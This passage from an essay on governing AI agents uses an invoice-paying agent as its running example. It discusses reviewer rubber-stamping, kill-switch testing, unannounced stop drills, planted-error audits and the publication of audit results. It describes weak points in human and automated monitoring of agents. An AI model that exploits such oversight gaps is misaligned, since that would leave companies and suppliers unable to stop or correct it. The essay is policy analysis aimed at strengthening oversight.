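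Agents also increase the number of decisions people must review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, but warns that people who must approve each decision start to rubber-stamp them as the workload grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says the EU's AI Act expects overseers to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, resist the tendency to over-rely on the system, and intervene or override it when necessary. The invoice company's clerk would have one minute per payment to do all this.

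The objection applies more strongly to judging an agent's decisions than to halting it. A clerk may be unable to tell whether an account number is right, but the company can test whether cancelling the bank credential stops payments, and the result doesn't depend on who runs the test. The clerk faces the same difficulty in deciding whether to cancel the credential, so the company also needs tested triggers for cancelling it.

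Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve these justifications before the agency adopts the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. By his standard of evidence, if the invoice company's clerk misses half the test cases in the queue, the company shouldn't tell suppliers that human review protects them.

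### Giving outsiders something to check

Supporters of kill switches can reply that the public has good reason for trust when outsiders can verify the controls. Guccione told ITPro that a required kill switch would let organisations trust controls they can check rather than vendors' claims. A legal requirement alone wouldn't achieve this, because a company could install a switch and never test it. Perez therefore proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence that a decision to stop must be based on.

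An auditor could order a stop of the invoice agent one night, without warning, and time how long it takes. The auditor could also count how many planted errors the monitor and the clerk catch, and measure how long staff take to restart a working agent after a false alarm. Suppliers could then compare the company's promises with the results.

Audits can become a formality too. Many of Delinea's respondents left the same problems open for years even though they had auditors. Publishing unresolved findings would give companies more reason to fix them, but it could also put honest companies at a disadvantage. If the invoice company discloses that its slowest drill took 17 minutes, suppliers may prefer a competitor that discloses nothing. To prevent this, a common rule would have to require both companies to publish the same measurements.
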